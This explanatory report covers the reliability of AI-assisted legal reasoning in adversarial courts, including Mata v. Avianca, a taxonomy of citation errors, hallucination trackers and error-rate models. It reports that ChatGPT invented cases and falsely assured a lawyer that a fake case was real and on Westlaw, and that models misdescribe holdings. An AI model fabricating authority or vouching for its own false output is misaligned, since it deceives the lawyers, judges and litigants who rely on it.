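# The reliability of AI-assisted legal reasoning in adversarial courts, and how its errors are detected

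## How legal arguments reach a judge, and where AI enters

AI-assisted legal reasoning is the use of language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to research the law and write arguments for a court. Lawyers, self-represented litigants (parties without a lawyer) and some judges' staff use these tools. The best-known failure is the fabricated citation, which refers to a case that does not exist or joins one case's name to another case's reference.

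The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that report improper use of AI in a filing (any document a party submits to a court). According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the database held 1,058 US cases at the start of June 2026, about 60 percent involving self-represented litigants and the rest lawyers. It covers only errors that someone noticed and a court then wrote about, so the total number is unknown.

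In the adversarial courts of the United States, England and other common-law countries, each side investigates and argues its own case, and a judge who has done neither decides between them. The harm an AI error does there depends on who reads the filing, how much time they have, and whether they can look anything up.

### One motion, from brief to appeal

A motion is a request for a ruling. In a motion to dismiss, for example, a defendant asks the judge to end a lawsuit at the outset, perhaps because the plaintiff sued too late. The *EDNY and SDNY Joint Local Rules* (2026), shared by the two federal trial courts that cover New York City, the Southern and Eastern Districts of New York, require the defendant to file a memorandum of law, or brief, setting out the authorities it relies on. An authority is a decided case, statute or rule that a party cites to support a legal proposition. The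 lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs the brief vouches for a reasonable inquiry into the law, so the duty to check starts with the signer.

The plaintiff then has 14 days to file an opposition, and the defendant has seven more to reply. In disputes over the exchange of evidence, these periods shrink to seven days and two. No rule in this timetable requires the opponent to look up every case the other side cites, but an opponent has an incentive to check, because finding that a case does not support the point it was cited for provides a strong argument. The timetable includes no response to the reply brief, so the plaintiff has no scheduled opportunity to challenge an error that first appears there.

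Looking up a decision takes access as well as time, and many decisions exist only in commercial databases. When one side has no lawyer, the S.D.N.Y. and E.D.N.Y. rules require opposing counsel to provide copies of any such decisions they cite.

The papers next reach the judge's chambers, where a law clerk, often a recent law graduate, reads them. The *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and training agency, says that adequate research includes checking that the lawyers' authorities are relevant and accurately cited, and searching for controlling precedent that both sides missed. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2025), a writing guide for clerks and interns, similarly advises them to start from the briefs, verify the parties' positions, and look for authority the parties did not cite.

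In practice, how thoroughly a clerk checks the arguments depends on the judge and the document. For example, a clerk may write a bench memo summarizing the dispute before oral argument. According to the Federal Judicial Center, most judges want this memo to be only a page or two and do not expect much independent research for it.

Some judges hear argument on a motion and others decide from the papers. The ruling may be a full opinion, a short order, or a single word, "Granted" or "Denied". A one-word ruling leaves no way to tell whether a particular case affected the result. When the judge writes an opinion, the clerk checks its citations too, confirming that each case stands for the point it supports and that the names, volume, page and year are right. The Center recommends that a second clerk do this on the last draft.

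In the New York courts, a losing party who thinks the judge overlooked a controlling decision has 14 days to ask for reconsideration. If the ruling ends the case, the party can also appeal, normally to three judges who work from new briefs and the trial court's record. An appeal means new people read the same citations, but it takes months and costs money, and many parties never bring one.

### What a citation contains, and what a citator adds

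A legal authority is binding if the court must follow it and persuasive if the court may choose whether to follow it. A federal trial judge in New York must follow the US Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for that region. A ruling from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, is only persuasive there. State court rulings can bind a federal judge when the case turns on state law. The binding part of a decision is its holding, which is what the court had to decide to resolve the case. Passing remarks, which lawyers call dicta, are not binding. A brief can therefore quote a real case word for word and still mislead the judge about whether the quoted passage is binding.

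Here is a real citation: *Fishoff v. Coty Inc.*, 634 F.3d 647, 654 (2d Cir. 2011). The names are those of the parties. "F.3d" is the reporter, the series that publishes the decision, in this instance the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, and 634 is the volume. The decision starts on page 647. The second page number, 654, is the pincite, the exact page where the cited point is supposed to appear. The parentheses give the court and the year. Decisions that no reporter prints carry a database number instead, such as one beginning "2019 WL" for Westlaw, one of the two big commercial research services. (The other is Lexis.)

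Because the citation format is rigid, anyone with a database can type in "634 F.3d 647" and see within seconds whether the case is there. Checking whether page 654 supports the sentence in the brief takes longer, because it requires reading that page and probably a good deal around it.

Even if a decision exists and is cited accurately, a later court may have overruled it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and flags any that overrule or limit it. The main American citators are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. A 2025 Westlaw copy of S.D.N.Y.'s *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) carries a yellow flag and a note that a federal court in Wyoming "distinguished" it in February 2025, meaning that the court found the new case different enough that the earlier ruling did not control it. *Mata* remains good law, but the flag is a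 reason to read the Wyoming decision. Citators' lists also differ. In June 2026, the UNC Law Library counted 289 later citations of *Mata* in Shepard's and 265 in KeyCite.

### Why judges mostly keep to the parties' points

American judges mostly rely on the parties' arguments instead of researching each dispute from scratch, partly for lack of time and partly because of a principle lawyers call party presentation. In *Clark v. Sweeney*, decided in November 2025, the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court for turning a prisoner's simple complaint about ineffective counsel into a different claim that the prisoner had not made. Under the principle, the parties "frame the issues for decision", and the court acts as a neutral arbiter of what they present.

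The Supreme Court called the party presentation principle "supple, not ironclad" in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), which leaves courts a modest role in raising points themselves. The JD Supra commentary *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court* notes that courts often treat the principle as discretionary, and there are examples of courts deciding nearly every kind of issue that parties had forfeited.

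Party presentation governs which issues the court decides. Judges can still look up the cases a brief cites, and clerks have instructions to do so. In practice, however, party presentation tends to focus chambers' attention on the points the parties dispute, so chambers are less likely to check a false statement of law that the opponent does not challenge.

### How a language model writes, and how it can invent a case

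A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers produce the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing writing, then train it further to give answers that people find useful. The resulting model can explain a legal doctrine or draft a respectable brief. But it does so using statistical patterns learned from its training text, and this basic process doesn't involve consulting a list of decided cases.

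A language model usually retains enough from its training text to correctly cite a famous case, which thousands of documents cite in the same form. On an obscure point, it may retain too little to produce a real case, but it can still reproduce the general form of a citation: two names around a "v.", a volume, a reporter, a page, a court, and a year. A request for supporting cases makes text in that form likely to follow, whether or not any supporting case exists. The resulting citation is properly formatted but false, and it reads as smoothly as a real one. Asking the model whether the case is real may not help, because the same process generates the reply.

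The main remedy is retrieval. Software searches a database of real decisions and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. This makes wholly invented cases less likely, but it does not prevent misrepresented authority, where a real case is cited for something it does not support. The search can also miss the most important decision.

An agent goes further by working in steps. The model generates a search, receives the results as new text, and then chooses whether to search again, open a full opinion, or perhaps run a citator. Many current chatbots and legal research products work this way, though ChatGPT did not in early 2023.

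AI can enter at every stage of the motion described above. The signer may draft with it, the opponent may use it to look for mistakes in the signer's brief, and a clerk may use it to summarize both sides' briefs. The people who have put AI-generated errors into legal documents include at least one judge, according to UNC Law Library.

### Mata v. Avianca

The case that made the problem famous began as a personal injury claim. Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He sued in state court in 2020, while the airline was in bankruptcy, and the parties agreed to drop that suit. He sued again in February 2022, and Avianca moved the case to federal court in Manhattan.

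In January 2023 the airline moved to dismiss the case. The Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights, allows two years to sue, and Mata had taken longer. His lawyers needed legal authority for the argument that Avianca's bankruptcy had "tolled," or paused, the deadline.

Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, issued on June 22, 2023, reconstructs what the lawyers did next. Steven Schwartz had handled the case from the start but could not practice in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filings while Schwartz kept doing the work. Their firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its subscription to a third service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and family members, and thought it was "a super search engine". He first told it to argue that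 the bankruptcy tolled the deadline, and it produced general discussion but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases, and got all of them. In the research prompts that Castel quoted, Schwartz never asked whether the law might go against his argument.

In *Affirmation in Opposition*, filed on March 1, LoDuca (2023) told the court that the Eleventh Circuit had addressed this question in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). He included a long quotation in which the appeals court agreed that the time limit for suing had been paused. The citation was properly formatted, but the case did not exist. Page 1339 of that volume falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court. The filing also cited a *Miller v. United Airlines*, supposedly from the Second Circuit. Had the cases existed, *Miller* would have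 bound a New York judge on the treaty that preceded the Montreal Convention, while *Varghese* would have been only persuasive. LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury after reading it for flow and grammar, without looking up any of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers filed a five-page reply two weeks later. They wrote that they could not locate most of the cases, listed seven by name, and added that the few they had found did not support the points Mata's side cited them for. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and assumed that ChatGPT had found the cases in a source that was hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. He had searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but his testimony does not make clear whether he searched before or after the first filing.

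Neither lawyer withdrew anything. Castel could not find some of the cases either, and on April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions, warning that he would otherwise dismiss the case. LoDuca got an extra week by falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 he filed text that Schwartz had put together for eight of the nine decisions. The invented ones had docket numbers and the names of real judges, so they looked like judicial opinions at a glance, but they were not credible when read. *Varghese* began as a wrongful-death claim and turned into a different man's complaint about being bumped from an overbooked flight, and another opinion cited itself as precedent.

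Castel looked up the cited pages, and some of what he found fits the pattern-matching account above rather well. The Supreme Court decided the real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, and it appears at 516 U.S. 217. The fabricated case was cited as 516 F.3d 1237, with the same name and volume number but a different reporter, court and year. *In re BDC 56 LLC*, which is actually at 330 F.3d 111, was cited as 330 B.R. 466.

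The judge asked the Eleventh Circuit about *Varghese*. Castel (2023) reported in *Order to Show Cause* on May 4 that the court's clerk had found no party by that name in its electronic records, which go back to 2010, and that the docket number belonged to a different case. Schwartz did not admit where the cases had come from until May 25. He attached screenshots that showed him asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and getting the answer that it was, and that it was available on Westlaw and Lexis. His affidavit implied that he had asked before relying on the case in court, but according to a later declaration, he asked after the judge's May order.

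Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He penalized the lawyers for their conduct and saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up after Avianca's reply or after his April orders. In a separate ruling the same day, he dismissed Mata's suit, holding that the treaty's two-year limit cannot be tolled, the opposite of what the invented cases held.

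Castel attached the false *Varghese* case to his opinion as a warning, with a do-not-cite watermark. Westlaw and Lexis loaded its full text, with live links on the citations inside, and took a few days to replace it with an image, according to UNC Law Library.

The errors in *Mata* were easy to catch compared with what courts see now, because the cited cases did not exist and the opposing lawyers had a database and a reason to check. It is much harder for a litigant who cannot afford Westlaw to notice that a filing subtly misstates the holding of a real case. This raises the questions of whether the people who build and use AI tools can make errors rare enough for a contested case, and whether anyone will catch the errors that do reach a filing before a judge relies on them.

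## The kinds of error AI makes in legal argument

Some errors in AI-assisted briefs are even harder to catch than invented cases and misstated holdings. If the lawyer leaves out a decision, for example, the reader has no citation to look up.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses filings from real US lawsuits to divide citation errors into five types: non-existent citations, mismatched names and references, wrong pincites, altered quotations and misrepresented content. A single citation can contain several of these errors. The list doesn't cover every error in a brief, because a lawyer can cite every case accurately and still rely on overruled law, omit a contrary decision, misstate the evidence or draw a conclusion that does not follow.

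### Errors in the citation or the sentence it supports

A non-existent citation matches no real case. One example is "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a self-represented plaintiff cited in *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a 2025 case in the Nevada federal court.

In a mismatched citation, the name belongs to one case and the reference to another. A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (2025) cited a Pennsylvania appeals court decision, *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, as 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York.

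Non-existent citations and mismatched ones both count as fabricated, and looking up the reference exposes either. When the reference leads to a different case, the name is worth searching for too, because the named case may exist elsewhere and may even support the argument. *Varghese*, from the *Mata* case, is a borderline example. Its reference pointed to a page inside a real decision, but no case called *Varghese* existed, so it fits better with the non-existent citations.

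A failed lookup is weaker evidence of a citation error when the database has gaps. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that CourtListener, a free collection run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million on file. Liu and colleagues still found that CourtListener lookups returned nothing for 132 correct citations in their test material.

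A wrong pincite gives the right case but the wrong page. An appeal brief in *GameTek v. Zynga*, filed before ChatGPT existed, cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for something on page 68. A reader can correct that in a minute. But in a long opinion, a wrong or missing pincite can hide the fact that no passage supports the claim. In 2024 an Ohio federal court warned a lawyer who had given no page numbers that it would disregard such citations in future. Checking a pincite can cost money, because for many decisions only Westlaw and Lexis have the official page numbers.

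In an altered quotation, the words between the quotation marks do not appear in the cited case. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* (2025) quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* on the power of courts "to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct." *Chambers* deals with that power but does not contain the quotation.

A more serious example comes from *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms*, which the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided on May 15, 2026. Nikko D'Ambrosio had sued over posts about him in a Facebook group where women discuss Chicago-area men they have dated. One of his claims relied on a new Illinois statute against doxing, which means publishing someone's identifying information to harm or harass them. In the opinion, available on FindLaw as *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms Inc*, Judge Hamilton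 went through the doxing section of D'Ambrosio's brief almost sentence by sentence.

D'Ambrosio's lawyer wrote that federal privacy standards protect "any unique identifier that permits the physical or online contacting" of a person, and cited *FTC v. Accusearch*, 570 F.3d 1187 (10th Cir. 2009). The citation is real, so checking that the case existed would not have revealed a problem. But the case concerned telecommunications customers' information, and the words "unique", "identifier" and "contacting" do not appear in the opinion. Searching the text for any one of them would have shown that the quoted phrase was not there.

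The lawyer had also quoted findings by the state legislature about "cyber vigilantism" that the judges could not locate in any published version of the law. Hamilton wrote that the errors bore "the hallmarks" of AI misuse and noted that the law firm advertised its use of AI on its website. The court did not determine how the errors arose.

The last of the five types is misrepresented content, where a filing cites a real case for a proposition the case does not support. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), a defense lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but *Blackwell* does not address that point.

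*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how close misdescribing a case is to altering a quotation. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations, and the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. This made the errors harder to spot.

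A word search can show that a quotation is false, but not that a case fails to support a point, because the support could be anywhere in the opinion and in different words. Asking a model the same question again is no substitute for reading the opinion. Liu and colleagues at Princeton used Westlaw to check 300 statements of what a case had held, which language models had written for a 2024 study. In that study's data, 115 of the statements were marked as sound because the model had given consistent answers. Liu and colleagues could confirm only 42 of the 300.

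### Errors that a citation check cannot see

Some cited decisions are real and say what the brief claims, but are no longer law. Charlotin records two examples from January 2026, *Tolbert v. State* in Georgia and *Riverchase v. Goldwyn* in Kansas. In each, someone relied on an overturned case. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citator reveals when a decision is no longer law, but the established ones require a paid subscription, and Free Law Project is still building a free one. Citing a set-aside decision is not always an error. One appeal brief in the Princeton data cited *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* and noted that the court had later vacated the judgment on other grounds, which tells the judge what they need to know.

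Omitted contrary authority is harder to find. In *D'Ambrosio*, the lawyer wrote that Illinois courts had "consistently recognized" a flexible reading of the doxing statute, but cited nothing. The judges searched Westlaw and Lexis and found only one Illinois decision that had cited the statute by the time the brief was filed, *Younge v. Berman*. The state court had ruled there that publishing a photograph of an official's house was not doxing, because nothing in the picture directly suggested who owned it. Hamilton wrote that *Younge*, if relevant at all, seemed to weigh against the flexible reading.

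That search was quick because the statute was so new. On an old question with hundreds of decisions, a reader can find what a brief has left out only by redoing the research. People probably make omissions more likely when they ask AI for supporting cases, as Schwartz did in *Mata*, and not for opposing ones. A model can also leave out something that would have helped. In the Harvey tests, models sometimes dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points that the client had no need to give up. Such a brief contains no false statement, and Hicks suggests that only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice the problem.

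Some errors are about facts in the record, which is the evidence and other papers already filed in the case, rather than about law. For *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, a Maryland federal case, Charlotin lists one invented and four misrepresented exhibits or submissions. Legal databases don't help with these errors, so someone has to compare the exhibit with what the brief says about it. If the brief doesn't say where in the exhibit to look, that can mean reading the whole exhibit.

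Finally, a lawyer can draw a conclusion that does not follow from an authority, even if they describe the authority accurately. D'Ambrosio argued that the Facebook group's fundraising had used his identity for a "commercial purpose", which Illinois law forbids without consent, and his lawyer drew on *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores*. In that case, Michael Jordan sued a grocery chain over a magazine page congratulating him, and the Seventh Circuit held in 2014 that the page was "commercial speech" under the First Amendment. The two phrases sound alike, but the court expressly declined to say whether the page broke the Illinois law. When the case went back to the trial judge, he refused to treat the First Amendment ruling as settling that question.

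The cheapest check that reliably exposes each type is as follows.

| Error | Check that exposes it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Look up the reference and the name | Seconds, if the database is complete |
| Mismatched name and reference | Look up the reference and compare the names | Seconds, plus a search for the named case |
| Wrong pincite | Read the cited page | One page, in a copy with official page numbers |
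| Altered quotation | Search the opinion for the quoted words | A minute or two with the full text |
| Misrepresented content | Read the opinion | Up to the whole case |
| Overruled law | Run a citator, then read the later decision | A subscription and a second case |
| Misstated record | Compare the claim with the exhibit or transcript | One page, or the whole document if there is no page reference |
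| Omitted contrary authority | Research the question independently | Redoing the research |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Work through the argument alongside its authorities | Reading the main cases, plus legal judgment |

Software follows roughly the same order as people, except that it does worst on pincites, largely because it often lacks the page numbers.

### Hard cases

Part of a lawyer's job is to argue for extending precedents, so an aggressive reading is not necessarily an error. It helps to separate what a court held from what a lawyer argues should follow from it. If D'Ambrosio's lawyer had written that *Jordan* concerned only the First Amendment, and then argued that the same reasoning should apply to the Illinois statute, the lawyer would have made a weak argument but described the case accurately to the judges.

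In the same opinion, the judges themselves stretched a precedent. An Illinois appeals court had ruled that a magazine had no commercial purpose when it printed a photograph of two gardening contest winners, even though the magazine depended on advertising. Judge Hamilton applied that reasoning to the advertisements Meta shows beside Facebook posts. In a footnote, he disclosed that the state court had also classified the magazine story as news, and said his own court was not deciding whether the Facebook posts were news.

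Two competent, candid lawyers can read the same opinion and disagree about what it held. The Princeton test set probably contains few such disagreements. Many of its misrepresentations were created by altering a holding until it was plainly wrong, so a checker that does well on them may still do poorly on a real brief that distorts a holding only slightly.

A paraphrase inside quotation marks counts as an altered quotation, whatever the writer intended. In *GameTek*, the brief quoted the Supreme Court as writing "so theoretical and broad", where the Court had written "so abstract and sweeping". The difference matters in patent law, even if the phrases might pass as synonyms in ordinary English, because a claim to an abstract idea cannot receive a patent and judges argue over the word "abstract". Removing the quotation marks fixes this sort of error only if the paraphrase is accurate, which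 is why the correction in *Leiske* failed. Liu and colleagues do not penalize a checker for missing harmless differences of style, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking".

Some citation errors are ordinary typing errors. Liu and colleagues built most of their test from 245 appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and still found more than ten slips by the lawyers who wrote them. One had typed 216 F.3d 659 for a case at 276 F.3d 659, and another had written "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. The first error fails a lookup just as an invented case would. Unlike an invented case, though, it has an original, which a search for the name finds one digit away, and that case says what the brief needs it to say.

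An error's category does not show whether a person or an AI made it. Liu and colleagues cite a federal case in Puerto Rico that dealt with a made-up citation in 2009. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, a lawyer had cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation. According to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), the lawyer denied using AI and later admitted copying the cases from another brief, which could not be located. A model may well have invented them, but if so, the error then spread by ordinary copying.

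### What Charlotin's database counts, and what it leaves out

Anyone who counts AI errors must decide how to treat errors of uncertain origin. Charlotin includes a decision when the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a matter of judgment. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained invented material, but Charlotin notes that he found at least two examples with his own checking software.

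Other trackers include cases in which AI use is unconfirmed. On December 4, 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them and denied using generative AI for the section containing them, and the court did not determine where they came from. *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) pointed out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents. In Britain, a barrister's tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached a hundred in October by counting suspected cases along with confirmed ones.

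Charlotin started his list of AI hallucination cases in April 2025. It held 116 cases from 12 countries when Willison (2025) wrote about it that May in *AI Hallucination Cases*, 912 by late January 2026, and 2,184 by October 10. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a slightly later count of 2,203 matters, of which 1,264 are from 2026, more than from all earlier years together. In 933 of the 2,203, about 42 percent, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 by November 23.

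The number of decisions per quarter may have peaked. Robert gives Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 as 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues wrote in June that the number of affected filings was growing steadily, but their chart shows a cumulative total, which cannot fall. It is too early to be confident about the decline, because Charlotin relies partly on referrals and searches and may still add decisions from recent months. Courts may also be writing less about errors that no longer surprise them. If models now invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, the count could fall without filings becoming more accurate.

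The most detailed US breakdown comes from Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that downloaded the list on October 12. Of 1,492 US entries, 885 (59 percent) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39 percent) involved lawyers. The rest mostly involved experts, judges and prosecutors. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 already listed for 2026.

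We can't tell from this whether self-represented litigants make more errors per filing or whether lawyers' work is getting worse, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The list would grow if twice as many people used AI, even if each was as careful as before. Comparisons between tools have the same problem. Courts identified a tool in only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries, and about 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, which may reflect how many people use these models.

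The first number is uncertain too. The list omits errors that nobody notices or no court writes about, as well as decisions that Charlotin has not found. He told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there, so the large US share is weak evidence that American lawyers are more careless than others. Each row is also one decision, which can involve several errors. The entry for *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security* covers three invented cases, five false quotations and six misrepresentations.

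Subtle errors are the most likely to go unrecorded. Charlotin sorts the errors he finds into fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented and outdated material. Of the 50 most recent entries in the January 2026 list, 47 include at least one fabricated authority and only two include overturned law. None is labelled for an omitted decision or a conclusion that does not follow. That could be because AI rarely makes those mistakes, or because courts mainly report errors that take seconds to check.

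Charlotin himself does not think the problem is major. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He may be right about invented cases, given how many filings American courts receive. But a list of caught errors is weak evidence that uncaught ones are rare. To measure how common uncaught errors are, someone would have to pick filings at random, before anyone had complained about them, and check each one fully, including its reasoning.

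## What "reliable enough for court" means

If someone ran that audit and found that 2 percent of the citations in AI-assisted briefs were wrong, the error rate alone would not show whether the tools were reliable enough for court. That also depends on how many citations a brief contains, who checks them, how much harm a missed error does, and what people would do without the tools.

What "reliable enough" means also depends on whether people are describing a single citation, the answer to a legal question, a whole filing or the court's final decision. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another.

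### From one citation to a final decision

Let p be the chance that a citation is wrong, and n the number of citations in a filing. If errors are independent, all n citations are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a filing with 20 citations, the chance of at least one error is about 18 percent when p is 1 percent, and 64 percent when p is 5 percent. A judge who decides a motion may read three such briefs, with 60 citations in total.

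| Citations | p = 0.25% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 5% | 18% | 64% |
| 60 | 14% | 45% | 95% |

The two higher rates are plausible. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the best version of GPT-4o fabricated 1.23 percent of its citations and the later GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57 percent, not counting misdescribed cases. They also found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document. If p halves but n doubles, a filing's chance of containing an error barely changes. The longest brief they collected had 193 pages and over 1,000 citations. At that length, even an error rate of one in a thousand gives a 63 percent chance of at least one mistake.

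Real errors probably cluster in filings by people who did not check anything, or on subjects where the model had little training text, rather than occurring independently. Clustering puts the same number of errors in fewer filings. With 20 citations per filing and a 5 percent error rate, the average is one error per filing. If the errors came ten at a time, only one filing in ten would have any, compared with 64 in 100 if they were independent. So the formula probably overstates how many filings contain an error, and a filing with one known error deserves more suspicion than the average rate suggests.

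Legal answers raise a different problem, because an answer can be wrong even if all its citations are right. For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys write 413 research questions and list the elements a correct answer to each must contain, about nine on average. The strongest model they tested, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4 percent of the available credit, but only 42.9 percent of its answers had every element and valid sources. They treat the lower figure as the measure of reliability because a single missed exception can reverse a legal conclusion. This seems right for a contested case, where the opponent will look for the missing element. Still, the attorneys who graded a sample of answers agreed on individual elements only 83.4 percent of the time, so some answers that fail this test would satisfy a competent lawyer.

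Citation accuracy is weak evidence about whether courts decide cases correctly. Judge Castel dismissed Mata's suit despite the invented cases, so they did not change who won. A judge can also reach the wrong result from two briefs whose citations are all accurate, if neither mentions the controlling case.

### A chain of checkers

Several people can catch an error in a draft before a judge relies on it. Suppose a share p of the draft's citations are wrong. If the signer catches a share r1 of the wrong citations, the opponent a share r2 of those that remain, and the judge's chambers a share r3 of the rest, the remaining error rate is p(1 − r1)(1 − r2)(1 − r3).

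For example, suppose 5 percent of the citations in a draft are wrong, the signer catches 80 percent of the errors, and the opponent and the judge's chambers each catch half of the errors that reach them. Then 1 percent of citations are wrong at filing, 0.5 percent after the opponent checks them, and 0.25 percent after chambers does. About 5 percent of filings with 20 citations would still contain an error when the judge rules, compared with 64 percent of unchecked drafts.

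These catch rates are assumptions chosen to show how the model works. Researchers have measured how often checking software catches errors in test material, but the rates for real signers, opponents and judges are unknown and surely vary a lot from case to case. LoDuca read the *Mata* filing only for flow and grammar, so r1 was zero for invented cases. If the signer in the example checks nothing, about 22 percent of filings still contain an error at the end, instead of 5 percent. If the opponent cannot check either, perhaps because they have no lawyer and no Westlaw account, the figure rises to about 40 percent.

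The multiplication also depends on each checker being as likely to catch the errors the others missed as any other error. Suppose that a fifth of the errors are misdescribed holdings and the rest are invented cases, and that all three checkers only look up whether the cited cases exist. The signer finds every invented case, which is still 80 percent of all errors. The opponent and the chambers, if each started from the original draft, would find only invented cases, amounting to 50 percent of all errors. Separate tests of the three checkers would therefore give the same 80, 50 and 50 percent as before. But when they check in sequence, the opponent and the chambers find no errors, because the signer has already removed every invented case. One percent of citations remain wrong, four times as many as in the first example, and about 18 percent of filings contain an error.

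The chain could realistically fail this way. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns against relying on tools that verify only that an authority exists, and a hurried person who types in the reference and moves on checks no more than that.

Adding a second AI system as a checker is of limited help because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on general multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies had built the models.

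A different kind of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. On grading tasks, the ordinary models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev. Mixing models may still be worthwhile, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) got the most independent information by combining leading commercial models with openly downloadable ones.

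Changing the task may matter as much as changing the model. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a model calculated answers to tax problems with contradictory facts, but reported the contradictions when asked to check the same facts. Shared errors therefore weaken a chain of AI checkers but do not make it useless. However, the experiment used contradictions planted in the questions, which are easier to see than a missing precedent.

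### Rival standards for "enough"

One common standard is that AI-assisted work should be no worse than a competent lawyer's. Courts already rely on lawyers' briefs that sometimes contain mistakes. A false citation misleads a judge just as much if a person wrote it. So if AI-assisted briefs contain no more errors than lawyers' briefs, courts have no reason to hold them to a higher standard.

Equal numbers of errors do not necessarily do equal harm. A lawyer who types 216 for 276 is one digit away from a real case, but no correction to the citation will turn up an invented one. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works at a New York appellate court, separates how often a tool fails from how severe the failure is and how likely someone is to catch it. Williams notes that existing studies of legal AI measure only the first. At a New York State Bar Association hearing, a representative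 of pro bono groups testified that AI tools are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable. If so, readers may check AI output less carefully than they should. And if AI makes briefs so cheap that people file twice as many, judges will have twice as many errors to find at the same error rate.

Many litigants would not otherwise have a competent lawyer. Low-income Americans do not get enough help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems, according to a figure Williams cites. This suggests a second standard, that a tool should leave litigants no worse off than they would be without it. The argument is that a tool that makes many mistakes can still be better than no help, and that withholding it until it matches a lawyer hurts the people it could have helped.

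But even the claim that the tool is better than no help needs evidence. Some judges report that AI has made self-represented litigants' filings better organized without improving the arguments, and Williams found no research on whether these litigants can judge the quality of what the tools write. Litigants can also be penalized for citing an invented case, a risk they would avoid by giving a plain account of the facts. The comparison also leaves out the opponent, who pays to answer the false citations. If the opponent is also poor and without a lawyer, the tool may just move the harm from one litigant to the other.

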